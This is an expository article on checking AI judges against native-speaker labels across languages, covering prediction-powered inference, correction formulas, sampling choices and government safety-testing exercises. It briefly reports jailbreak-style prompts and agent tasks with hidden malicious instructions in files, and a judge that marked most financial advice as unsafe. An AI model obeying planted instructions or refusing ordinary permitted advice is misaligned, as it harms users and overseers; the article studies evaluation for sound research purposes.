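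When people disagree with a model, the people can be wrong surprisingly often. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked human labels of arguments about the minimum wage. GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators on 31 arguments, and the review found it was right about 13 of them. OpenAI's o3-mini was right about 10 of 35. These were English texts that needed no local knowledge, so native speakers' labels on cultural matters may be more reliable.

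The Amharic and minimum-wage reviews checked only items that the model's output had cast doubt on. A translator's mistake that the metric scored highly would therefore go unnoticed. The paper on arguments acknowledges that annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them, which would add to the models' errors. Reviewers should also check a random sample of agreements, as the researchers did with the South Asian translations.

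Human corrections are not always improvements. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (2026) describes 4,335 pairs of translations in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, each made up of a machine translation and a version that a person had edited. In three of the five languages, annotators mostly preferred the unedited version, and some edits had made the text less fluent. Those edits may still have been useful, since an edit can correct a factual error while making the sentence read worse. But a project that treats the human version as correct by definition would penalise an AI judge for preferring the same translations that native speakers did.

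### People who read a lot of AI-written text

People's judgments could also drift towards the models' without anyone cheating. More and more online text is AI-written, as Doğruöz and colleagues note, and many people talk to chatbots every day. An Estonian who has read hundreds of chatbot messages that introduce the writer as "Harald siin" may stop finding the phrase odd. It might even become normal Estonian, and then the judge that accepted it would be correct.

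Nobody appears to have measured whether this has made native speakers worse at noticing errors in AI-written text. The closest evidence comes from the returning PRISM participants, most of whom stood by their earlier wishes for how an AI should behave, although far more of them now used AI daily. But they were reporting their own preferences, and people whose sense of a language had changed might not notice the change.

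Researchers could test whether using chatbots leads people to miss the same errors as AI judges by giving the same text with planted errors to heavy and light chatbot users from the same place. If the heavy users missed more of the errors that AI judges miss, exposure might be the reason, though the groups would also have to be similar in age and education. Repeating the test with new people every few years would show whether people and AI judges were increasingly missing the same errors. The testing would need to start soon, while there are still enough people who rarely use chatbots.

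## How far a few human labels can correct many AI verdicts

Native speakers can't mark as many responses as an AI judge can, but they can mark enough to correct the judge's average. The judge marks every response, and native speakers mark a random few hundred of them, called the doubly labelled subset. The developer then adjusts the judge's overall average by the average difference between the human and AI marks on that subset. This removes the judge's bias from the average, but it saves much less human work than one might expect from the low price of AI verdicts.

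### Correcting the judge's average

Here is an invented case. A chatbot has written 10,000 responses in one language, and an AI judge passes 85% of them. The developer picks 200 at random, and native speakers mark each one without seeing the judge's verdict:

| | Speaker passes | Speaker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 36 | 170 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

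The judge passed 170 of the 200 and the speakers passed 140, so the judge's pass rate was 15 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 15 points from 85% gives a corrected pass rate of 70%.

Researchers call this prediction-powered inference. The formula is older than the name: Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. If $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on response $i$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $h_i$ is the speaker's, the estimate is

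$$\hat\theta = \bar{j}_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i)$$

where $\bar{j}_N$ is the judge's average over the $N$ responses that only the judge has marked, and $n$ is the number that both have marked. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - j)}{n}$$

Here the first term is 0.1275/9,800, which is close to zero. The second is 0.1875/200, or about 0.00094. The square root of the sum gives a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the developer had used only the 200 human labels, the estimate would also have been 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the thousands of AI verdicts added almost no precision.

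The judge's own estimate of 85% is 15 points off, even though its standard error is less than 0.4 points. Having the judge mark another million responses would reduce the standard error but would not correct the 15-point error.

The judge can show whether the 200 responses were typical. If it had passed 87% of the other responses instead of 85%, the sample would look slightly worse than the rest, and the corrected estimate would rise from 70% to 72%. But this judge isn't very good at telling good responses from bad ones, so a full two-point adjustment would probably be too large.

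### Why 200 labels become 250

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that plain prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone when the variance of the judge's verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the human verdicts. In the example, the variance is 0.1275 and twice the covariance is 0.15, so the judge only just helps.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced a simple remedy, which is to give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

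$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n)$$

where $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{j}_n$ are the human and AI averages on the doubly labelled subset. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, j)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}$$

or about 0.58 here. The standard error falls to 2.9 points, which is what about 250 human labels would give without a judge.

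When the judge has marked far more responses than people have, $n$ human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's. In the example they agree 79% of the time, but $r$ is only 0.46. A correlation of 0.7 would make the labels worth nearly twice their number, and 0.9 would make them worth about five times as many.

AI judges' ratings can correlate weakly with real people's. Kawano and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5 nano, predict how PRISM's participants rated responses, and its predictions correlated 0.40 with the actual ratings. At that level, combining 1,000 human ratings with the AI's predictions gives about the same precision as 1,190 human ratings alone. The model was much better at predicting the average rating for each combination of model and conversation type (0.93), but a correction that works response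 by response can't make full use of that.

The method also works for scores more complicated than a pass rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but each score covers a whole query. A similar mismatch would arise if native speakers marked individual errors in a story but the developer wanted one score for the whole story.

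### The factor-of-two limit

A better judge would help more, but chatbots improve too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Their proof has four main assumptions:

- Both people and the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- People mark a random sample.
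- The method of correction is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples, and it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the responses.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model deserves a pass.

An example with 100 answers helps to explain the limit. Suppose 90 are good and 10 are bad, and the judge gets 10 verdicts wrong. Its agreement with people is 90% however those mistakes fall, but its usefulness varies a lot:

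| What the judge gets wrong | Squared correlation | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 good answers, catches every bad one | 0.44 | 180 |
| Fails 5 good answers, passes 5 bad ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 100 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers that the judge fails are good. If $f$ is the share of bad answers and the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, the best possible squared correlation is

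$$r^2 = \frac{1 - 2f}{2(1 - f)}$$

This gets closer to one half as the model improves but never reaches it, so the labels are never worth quite twice their number.

The limit doesn't apply to the invented case with 200 labels, because the judge's 79% agreement is higher than the chatbot's 70% pass rate. A judge that is more accurate than the model it evaluates can produce a larger gain, but this one produced only about 25% because it missed 36 of the 60 bad responses.

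Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible gains on MMLU and on the English chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues used. Adding the AI verdicts helped less than doubling the number of human labels would, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass-or-fail verdict increased the gains somewhat. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on a model's age, and newer judges and the chatbots they evaluate both make fewer mistakes.

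An AI judge can reduce the need for human labels further when judging is easier than answering. In a more general version of the result, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. A judge might have that advantage with a simple language mistake in Bengali. It seems less likely to have it with the scent of jasmine in a Javanese story, since the judges tested on *JuICE* missed most thick errors.

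A judge that knows less than the chatbot can also reverse a ranking. Suppose several chatbots answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some others. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge, so the best chatbot gets the lowest score. Similarly, a chatbot could lose points for knowing a local custom that the judge doesn't.

### A correction borrowed from another language

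Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for every chatbot and every language. It would be cheaper to measure the judge's error rates once, say in English, and reuse them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the formula that people use for this, which comes from medical testing:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

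Here $p$ is the judge's pass rate, $q_1$ is the share of good responses that it passes, and $q_0$ is the share of bad responses that it fails. In the example with 200 labels, $q_1$ is 134/140, or 0.957, and $q_0$ is 24/60, or 0.40. The formula gives 70% again, but its standard error is 6.4 points, twice as large as using the human labels alone, because dividing by a denominator of only 0.36 magnifies every error. Chen and colleagues proved that when the judge is imperfect, this formula is always less precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference.

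The formula is attractive because $q_0$ and $q_1$ describe the judge, so they might stay the same from one language to the next. But suppose they differ in a second language, where the judge passes 95% of good responses but fails only 15% of bad ones, and half of the chatbot's responses are good. The judge will pass 90% of all responses. With the error rates from the first language, the formula turns that 90% into 84%. The developer would conclude that the chatbot is better in the second language (84% against 70%), when it is 20 points worse (50% against 70%).

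Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing models instead of languages. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Applying one correction to both models made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate than Qwen with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected verdicts were also wrong, but only by about half as much. The same formula with separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but its confidence intervals were too wide to be useful. Weighted prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

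Fiedler recommends checking $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each model before sharing a correction. A value near zero means the judge can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, and models with clearly different values shouldn't share a correction. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference between them, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points.

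A correction estimated in one language also seems unlikely to carry over fully to another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores in Hindi than in English for matching content, so subtracting an English correction from Hindi scores would leave some of the bias in place. To check whether a correction carries over, the developer needs human labels in the second language, and might as well use them to make a new correction.

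Some of the difference between languages can be removed without any human labels. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same programming work with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were about 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. To correct for this, the researchers worked out how far each judge $b$ in each language $\ell$ departs from what its own average and the language's average would predict:

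$$\hat\beta_{\ell b} = \bar{S}_{\ell b} - \bar{S}_{b} - \bar{S}_{\ell} + \bar{S}$$

The terms on the right are the judge's average in that language, the judge's average over all languages, the language's average over all judges, and the overall average. Subtracting $\hat\beta_{\ell b}$ from the scores makes the judges' rankings more consistent almost by design. Better evidence for the correction comes from a separate set of preferences in seven languages, where the panel's agreement with human choices rose from 68.7% to 76.6%.

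This correction can't remove an error that all the judges share. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of every judge scoring Swahili five points too low. Each judge's Swahili average and the overall Swahili average both drop by five, so the changes cancel out and the correction leaves the scores unchanged. Only people or another trusted source outside the panel could reveal the error. The method can also make scores less accurate if one judge is better at Swahili than the others, because it treats that judge's different scores as bias.

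*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In one version, those rates can differ between parts of the data. A developer could treat each language as one part, but would still need evidence about the judge's errors in each language.

Kawano and colleagues borrow information more cautiously. They first make a separate estimate for each part of the data, then pull it towards what the other parts predict:

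$$\text{final estimate} = \gamma \times \text{own estimate} + (1 - \gamma) \times \text{prediction}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

Here $d$ is the variance of the part's own estimate, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the parts usually differ from their predictions. A test on PRISM used a tenth of the human ratings to estimate average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The typical error was 2.5 points out of 100 with human ratings alone and 2.4 with the judge's ratings added. It fell to 1.5 when the method also pulled the estimates closer together and used details such as response length.

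That is a large improvement, but the method could be risky for a language that differs from the others. Suppose people have marked only 50 responses in such a language and passed half of them, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. The prediction from the other languages is 70%, and languages usually differ from their predictions by about 5 points. Then $\gamma$ is one third and the final estimate is 63%. If the true figure is 50%, the estimate misses two-thirds of the 20-point gap between that figure and the prediction, because people marked so few responses in that language.

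### Choosing what people mark

All of these corrections depend on how the developer picks the responses for people to mark. Companies often send people the responses that users have complained about, which are likely to be worse than average. Kawano and colleagues imitated this with PRISM by making responses that participants had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. The estimates came out too low, and larger samples only narrowed the confidence intervals, so the intervals missed the true value more often. Prediction-powered inference had the same problem, because the judge's errors in a biased sample don't represent its errors elsewhere.

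A developer can sample responses unevenly if they know each response's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance. A response with a 1% chance counts as 100 responses, and one with a 10% chance counts as ten. Responses collected through complaints can't be weighted properly because their chances of selection are unknown.

A popular alternative is to use two AI judges and send people the responses on which they disagree. This finds a lot of errors, since at least one judge must be wrong each time, but it never finds the errors that both judges make. Suppose two judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and the main judge is wrong about half of those. They agree on the other 9,000, and both are wrong about 20% of them. The main judge then makes 2,300 mistakes, and 1,800 of them are among the responses that nobody would send to a person. This is how 200 human labels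 would perform:

| How the developer chooses the 200 | Main judge's mistakes found | Standard error of its estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | about 46 | 3.0 points |
| 100 disagreements and 100 agreements, weighted | about 70 | 3.6 points |
| Disagreements only | about 100 | no estimate possible |

Someone collecting mistakes to improve the judge should send people plenty of disagreements, but estimating how often the judge is wrong calls for mostly agreements. In this example, the most precise estimate comes from having people mark about 176 agreements and 24 disagreements.

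The 20% figure is invented, but shared errors are common enough to matter, as Kohli's panel of nine judges showed. A native speaker may find these errors by reading a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

Disagreements between judges can also be a poor guide to errors. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges mark responses in six languages for safety, helpfulness, cultural sensitivity and other qualities. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice on subjects such as finance as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges passed much more of it. If a developer sent all these disagreements to native speakers, they would spend their time on a policy question that the developer could settle with one line in the instructions.

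### When a judge may replace an annotator

Instead of correcting a judge, a developer may want to know whether it can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this:

1. At least three people mark the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the judge marks them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
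3. The researcher works out how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The researcher subtracts a penalty from the person's figure, because people cost more, and tests whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

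The size of the penalty can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a speaker on 10, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. The judge scores 0.82, the share of items on which it does at least as well as the speaker, and the speaker scores 0.90 by the same measure. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the speaker's score of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If this speaker counts as an expert, the judge has to beat 0.70, and 0.82 is significantly higher (p is about 0.01). If the speaker counts as a crowdworker, the judge has to beat 0.80, and 0.82 is not significantly higher (p is about 0.35).

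The judge can therefore pass while being worse than a person, as long as the gap is no larger than the developer will accept in return for the savings. It also seems odd to apply the most generous standard to the judge when the people are experts. That makes sense if the penalty reflects only cost, but a native speaker of a language with few annotators may be expensive because nobody else can do the work.

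Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. The exception was a set of comparisons between chatbots' answers to the same English questions. That dataset is the source of the claim that AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time. Results also varied within a dataset. In one, the models that could read images passed when describing the colours in pictures of skin lesions but struggled with the shapes. Similarly, a judge could pass a test that pooled ten languages and still fail in one of them, so each language needs its own test.

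The original test compares the judge with individual people, which works best when each of them has marked many of the same items. Many projects give different items to different people, as *BLEnD* did on Prolific. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to this case. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and several human marks for each, then swaps one of those marks for the judge's. The judge passes if the marks agree with each other about as well after the swap as before. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups.

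### When people disagree about the right answer

Neither the corrections nor the replacement tests can show which human verdict is right. They compare the judge with whatever the developer decides to count as the truth, and that decision can matter more than the statistics. Suppose three native speakers mark each of 100 responses. All three pass 50 of them, two pass another 25, one passes another 15, and nobody passes the last 10. The chatbot's "true" pass rate depends on the rule:

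| Rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| At least one speaker passes the response | 90% |
| Most speakers pass it | 75% |
| Average share of speakers who pass it | 72% |
| All three speakers pass it | 50% |

Prediction-powered inference would correct the judge's estimate towards any of these figures and give a confidence interval for it. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of rule. *JuICE* kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, which is close to the first rule. That is sensible for building a list of clear errors, but a developer who wants to know how often the chatbot annoys somebody would do better with the last rule.

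Calderon and colleagues prove that when the answers to a question are separate categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. If three out of five residents think that childcare is a mother's job, the test rewards a judge for always agreeing with them and ignoring the other two. The researchers suggest a modified version that takes minority opinions into account. They also note that a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, and that a failure can be a useful warning that the instructions are unclear or the question has no single answer.

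People can also agree with each other and be wrong. In the example with 200 labels, the judge failed six responses that the speakers had passed. If those six contain errors that the speakers overlooked, the correction counts the judge's correct verdicts as mistakes. A review by a second speaker would help, but rechecking those six alone could only lower the pass rate, so the reviewer should also see the 36 responses that only the judge passed.

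Developers with a budget for 600 human verdicts can get one verdict on each of 600 responses or three on each of 200. If speakers pass 70% of responses and agree with each other moderately (kappa 0.5), the estimated pass rate has a standard error of 1.9 points under the first plan and 2.6 under the second. One verdict per response measures the pass rate more precisely, but it can't show whether speakers agree that a failed response is bad. A reasonable compromise is to get one verdict on most of the sample and three or more on a random part of it.

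## How human checks are used in practice

Most methods for correcting an AI judge start from human verdicts, but many projects collect none in the languages their judge works in. In 2026, Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed how researchers handle this. They searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, as of November 2025 and found 650 papers that mentioned AI judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data. In 33 of the 49, researchers used an AI judge to evaluate text.

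### What researchers check

The survey's appendix lists how the judge was checked in each of the 33 papers. Gold labels are labels that a dataset's makers treat as correct.

| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human or gold labels in every language covered | 15 |
| Human or gold labels in some of the languages | 3 |
| Human or gold labels in English only | 2 |
| Human or gold labels, languages unclear | 3 |
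| Only whether the judge was consistent | 2 |
| None | 8 |

Doğruöz and colleagues mainly object that researchers often check an AI judge in English and skip the languages where it is most likely to fail. For example, Mendonca and colleagues built a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated Zheng and colleagues' English chatbot questions into Arabic and had GPT-4 mark the answers. To support using GPT-4 this way, they cited its 85% agreement with people on the English originals.

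Despite these cases, the survey's conclusion that validation is "still mostly done for English only" is too strong. Of the 23 papers that compared the judge with human or gold labels, 15 did so in every language they covered and two did so only in English. The eight papers with no check look like the bigger problem, and three of them evaluated text in low-resource languages, including Nepali, Yoruba and Telugu. The 33 papers also cover no Indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific Islands, and only three languages from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba).

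A judge can also do badly in a check and still count among the 23. In a study of 37 languages, Sitaram and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of quality with people's and found almost no agreement beyond chance (kappa 0.03). In 15 of the 33 papers, all the judges came from one family of models, which was GPT in ten cases. Researchers who use the same judge will tend to miss the same errors.

Doğruöz and colleagues make four recommendations:

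- Check the judge in each language where it will work.
- Have people mark at least a small part of the data, and report who they are, which languages they know and what expertise they have.
- Use a simpler measure where it works as well. Software that compares the letters in a response with those in a reference answer can reveal that a model wrote in the wrong variety of a language, which a judge may overlook.
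- Test knowledge of a culture, or of a field such as law or medicine, separately from command of the language.

They also provide a checklist for authors and for the reviewers who decide what gets published. Reviewers could make a difference because they can easily ask authors which languages they checked the judge in.

### People marking a subset beside the judge

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), one of the 33 papers, describes a large check. It was part of a contest run by WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. The contest also included summaries and open-ended writing, such as a news article about a new shopping complex. No team sent in a valid entry, so the organisers ran 20 well-known models themselves.

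For the open-ended writing, people rated 16 models' responses to the same 46 questions in ten languages, a total of 7,360 responses. They scored each response from 1 to 7 on how well it followed instructions, how natural it sounded and how coherent it was. Thirteen AI judges then rated the responses using the same rating instructions. For the summaries, people rated 17 models, and the published analysis covers 12 languages.

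The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with people. "Models" is the share of pairs of models that a judge and people ranked in the same order; guessing would give 50%. "Responses" is the share of pairs of responses to the same request for which a judge and people agreed on whether the first was better, worse or equal; guessing would give 33%.

| Judge | Writing: models | Writing: responses | Summaries: models | Summaries: responses |
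|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 57% | 91% | 51% |
| Command A | 93% | 57% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91% | 57% | 89% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 44% | 72% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 45% | 71% | 37% |

The large judges ranked models very well. GPT-4.1 and the people agreed on the order of 95% of model pairs, which means they disagreed on about six of the 120 pairs that sixteen models make. This is impressive because the ten best models were within 0.26 points of each other on the seven-point scale. But GPT-4.1 judged individual responses poorly. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two chatbots, but not to decide whether a particular answer is good enough to send to a user.

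The summaries are a reason to be cautious even about the judges' rankings. GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from some models. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' rankings for summaries partly reflect superficial features of the text rather than the qualities the judges were supposed to rate.

In the translation part, people found problems that the automatic ranking had missed, even though that ranking combined five measures, including two AI judges. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, the models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. DeepSeek V3 also did much worse in Serbian than its automatic rank suggested. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers did not trust AI judges and instead compared the letters in each translation with the letters in a human translation, much as Doğruöz and colleagues recommend.

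The human ratings had limits too. The organisers could not afford to have people mark everything, and the ratings of Turkish and Swedish summaries arrived too late for the published analysis. The people rating summaries of multilingual reviews read many of the reviews in English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a translation error could have misled them about whether a summary was accurate. The organisers also dropped writing questions that produced very long responses and picked summaries that differed from one another, so the items were not a random sample. The ratings are still suitable for comparing judges, but a developer could not safely use them to correct a judge's average over all the responses.

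A lighter check is more realistic for a small team. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o sorted responses into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 of them, or 5%, and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (kappa 0.64). Most of the sample had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell whether a disagreement there was GPT-4o's mistake or the annotator's.

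### Local experts write the rubric and a model applies it

Experts can also put their knowledge into the instructions instead of marking responses. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, written by 261 experts. The experts include journalists, poets, a chess grandmaster and a specialist in the temples of Odisha. The questions are in 12 languages, counting English and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English).

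For each question, the experts supplied an ideal answer and a list of things that a response should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. Other experts reviewed the material. A model then reads each response and decides which criteria it meets. If criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points, and $m_k$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

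It is sensible to have experts write the rubric and an AI judge apply it. If an expert has written down that a strong smell of jasmine suggests a spirit, the judge can check whether a story fits without already having that knowledge. The same rubric can also be used to mark any number of models.

But the rubric covers only what the experts thought of. A response could meet every criterion and still contain a mistake that none of them covers. It could also give a good answer that the experts had not considered, and the judges in *CulturalRiddles* often rejected such answers. OpenAI describes how experts reviewed the questions, but reports no test of whether the grading model applies the criteria as the experts would. Having the experts and the model mark the same few hundred responses would settle this.

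OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed to answer acceptably, so low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. OpenAI warns that this filter may disadvantage its own models relative to competitors', and that scores are not comparable across languages because the questions differ.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track improvement within a family of models, but the filter complicates even that use. A model that can answer a question half the time will sometimes fail it by chance, and the filter keeps the question only when it does. A similar model tested later will get some of these questions right without being any better. OpenAI could avoid this by rerunning the older models on the final questions and using those scores as the baseline.

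### Governments testing together

The largest public comparisons of human and AI marking on safety come from governments. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

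*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the institutes also marked the responses. Most languages had only a few reviewers.

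The AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed on 5% or less.

These disagreement rates are less impressive when compared with that of a judge that accepts everything. People accepted about 79% of the responses on average, so such a judge would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time. The real judge did barely better than that in Japanese, although the comparison is rough because acceptance rates varied by language.

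Most often, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what the test needed and recommended a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user. A reviewer doesn't need local knowledge to see this problem, and clearer instructions might fix many cases like it.

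The Cantonese reviewers found problems that would be harder to fix with instructions. The judge did not account for regional context and was overconfident about whether an unfamiliar poem was real. The reviewers worked for Canada's institute and had translated the prompts for Hong Kong, but they marked the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law.

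*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, for a total of 2,808 attempts. Some tasks asked for fraud outright, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file or risked leaking private information. Two AI judges and human reviewers decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

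Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People passed only about 35% of the attempts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Both judges had disagreement rates about that high in their worst languages.

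Some disagreements were about what the user wanted. When a task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the AI judges classed the request as harmless. Other disagreements were about the rules. If an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some judges passed it for not having finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

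The exercises are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks, judges and marking procedure all changed. After feedback from the earlier exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them. Some annotators in the earlier exercise may have gone along with a verdict they had already seen, which would make that exercise's disagreement rates too low.

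### What companies report

Companies have published much less about how they check their judges. Anthropic lists multilingual work among the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5, but does not say in its overview who marked the results. The tests could have been translated exam questions marked by software or long responses marked by native speakers. OpenAI gave somewhat more detail in the system card for GPT-4o, the report that accompanied the model in 2024. The company worked with outside researchers and "language facilitators" to develop tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. But people who help develop a test do not necessarily mark the responses, so this is not evidence of a native-speaker check on a judge either.

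The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives stricter advice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. It recommends that developers validate AI judges separately for each language and culture before relying on them. It also recommends reporting results by language, along with how much the human raters disagreed, instead of as one overall score.

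Annotators who check for dangerous technical content need subject expertise as well as fluency. Few people, for example, know both Korean and chemistry well enough to judge whether a response in Korean would help someone make a chemical weapon. Export controls may also limit who can see the material, and it could leak through any extra translator or annotation website. An AI judge running on the developer's own computers avoids some of these problems, which makes it tempting in the areas where a missed error could do the most harm.

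### Should people keep marking routinely?

The first reasons to stop using human markers are cost and time. In the hypothetical budget for ten languages, human marking cost nearly £8 per response, compared with about 3p for the AI judge. Human ratings can also take several weeks, which is too long for a developer who releases a new version every month.

AI judges are also improving. In the WMT writing test, large judges were far better than small ones. Developers often only need to rank models. *JuICE* showed that people miss many errors too, and Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

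Some of these arguments support adding an AI judge more than they support removing human annotators. If each finds errors that the other misses, a developer who can afford both should use both. Without fresh human verdicts, nobody can tell whether a new AI judge is better at evaluating Telugu than the previous one. Closer agreement with other AI judges would not be enough to show improvement, because they might all make the same mistakes. The savings are also limited, because a judge no more accurate than the chatbot it marks can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed to measure the chatbot's pass rate.

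The evidence so far suggests that a judge's errors vary with the model and language it is judging. Fiedler found that the same judge made very different errors on two models' answers to the same questions, and the governments found large differences between languages. A human check therefore becomes less useful whenever the developer changes the chatbot, the judge or the kind of task. These changes now happen often, so one careful check per language is unlikely to last for years.

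### Which checks can keep up

Some arrangements cope with growth much better than others:

| Arrangement | What adds to the human work |
|---|---|
| People mark every response, as the governments did | More responses, models or languages |
| People mark a random sample | More models, languages or new versions |
| Experts write rubrics | New questions |

Having people mark every response was practical for 2,808 attempts by agents, but it would be impractical for a chatbot that answers millions of people a day.

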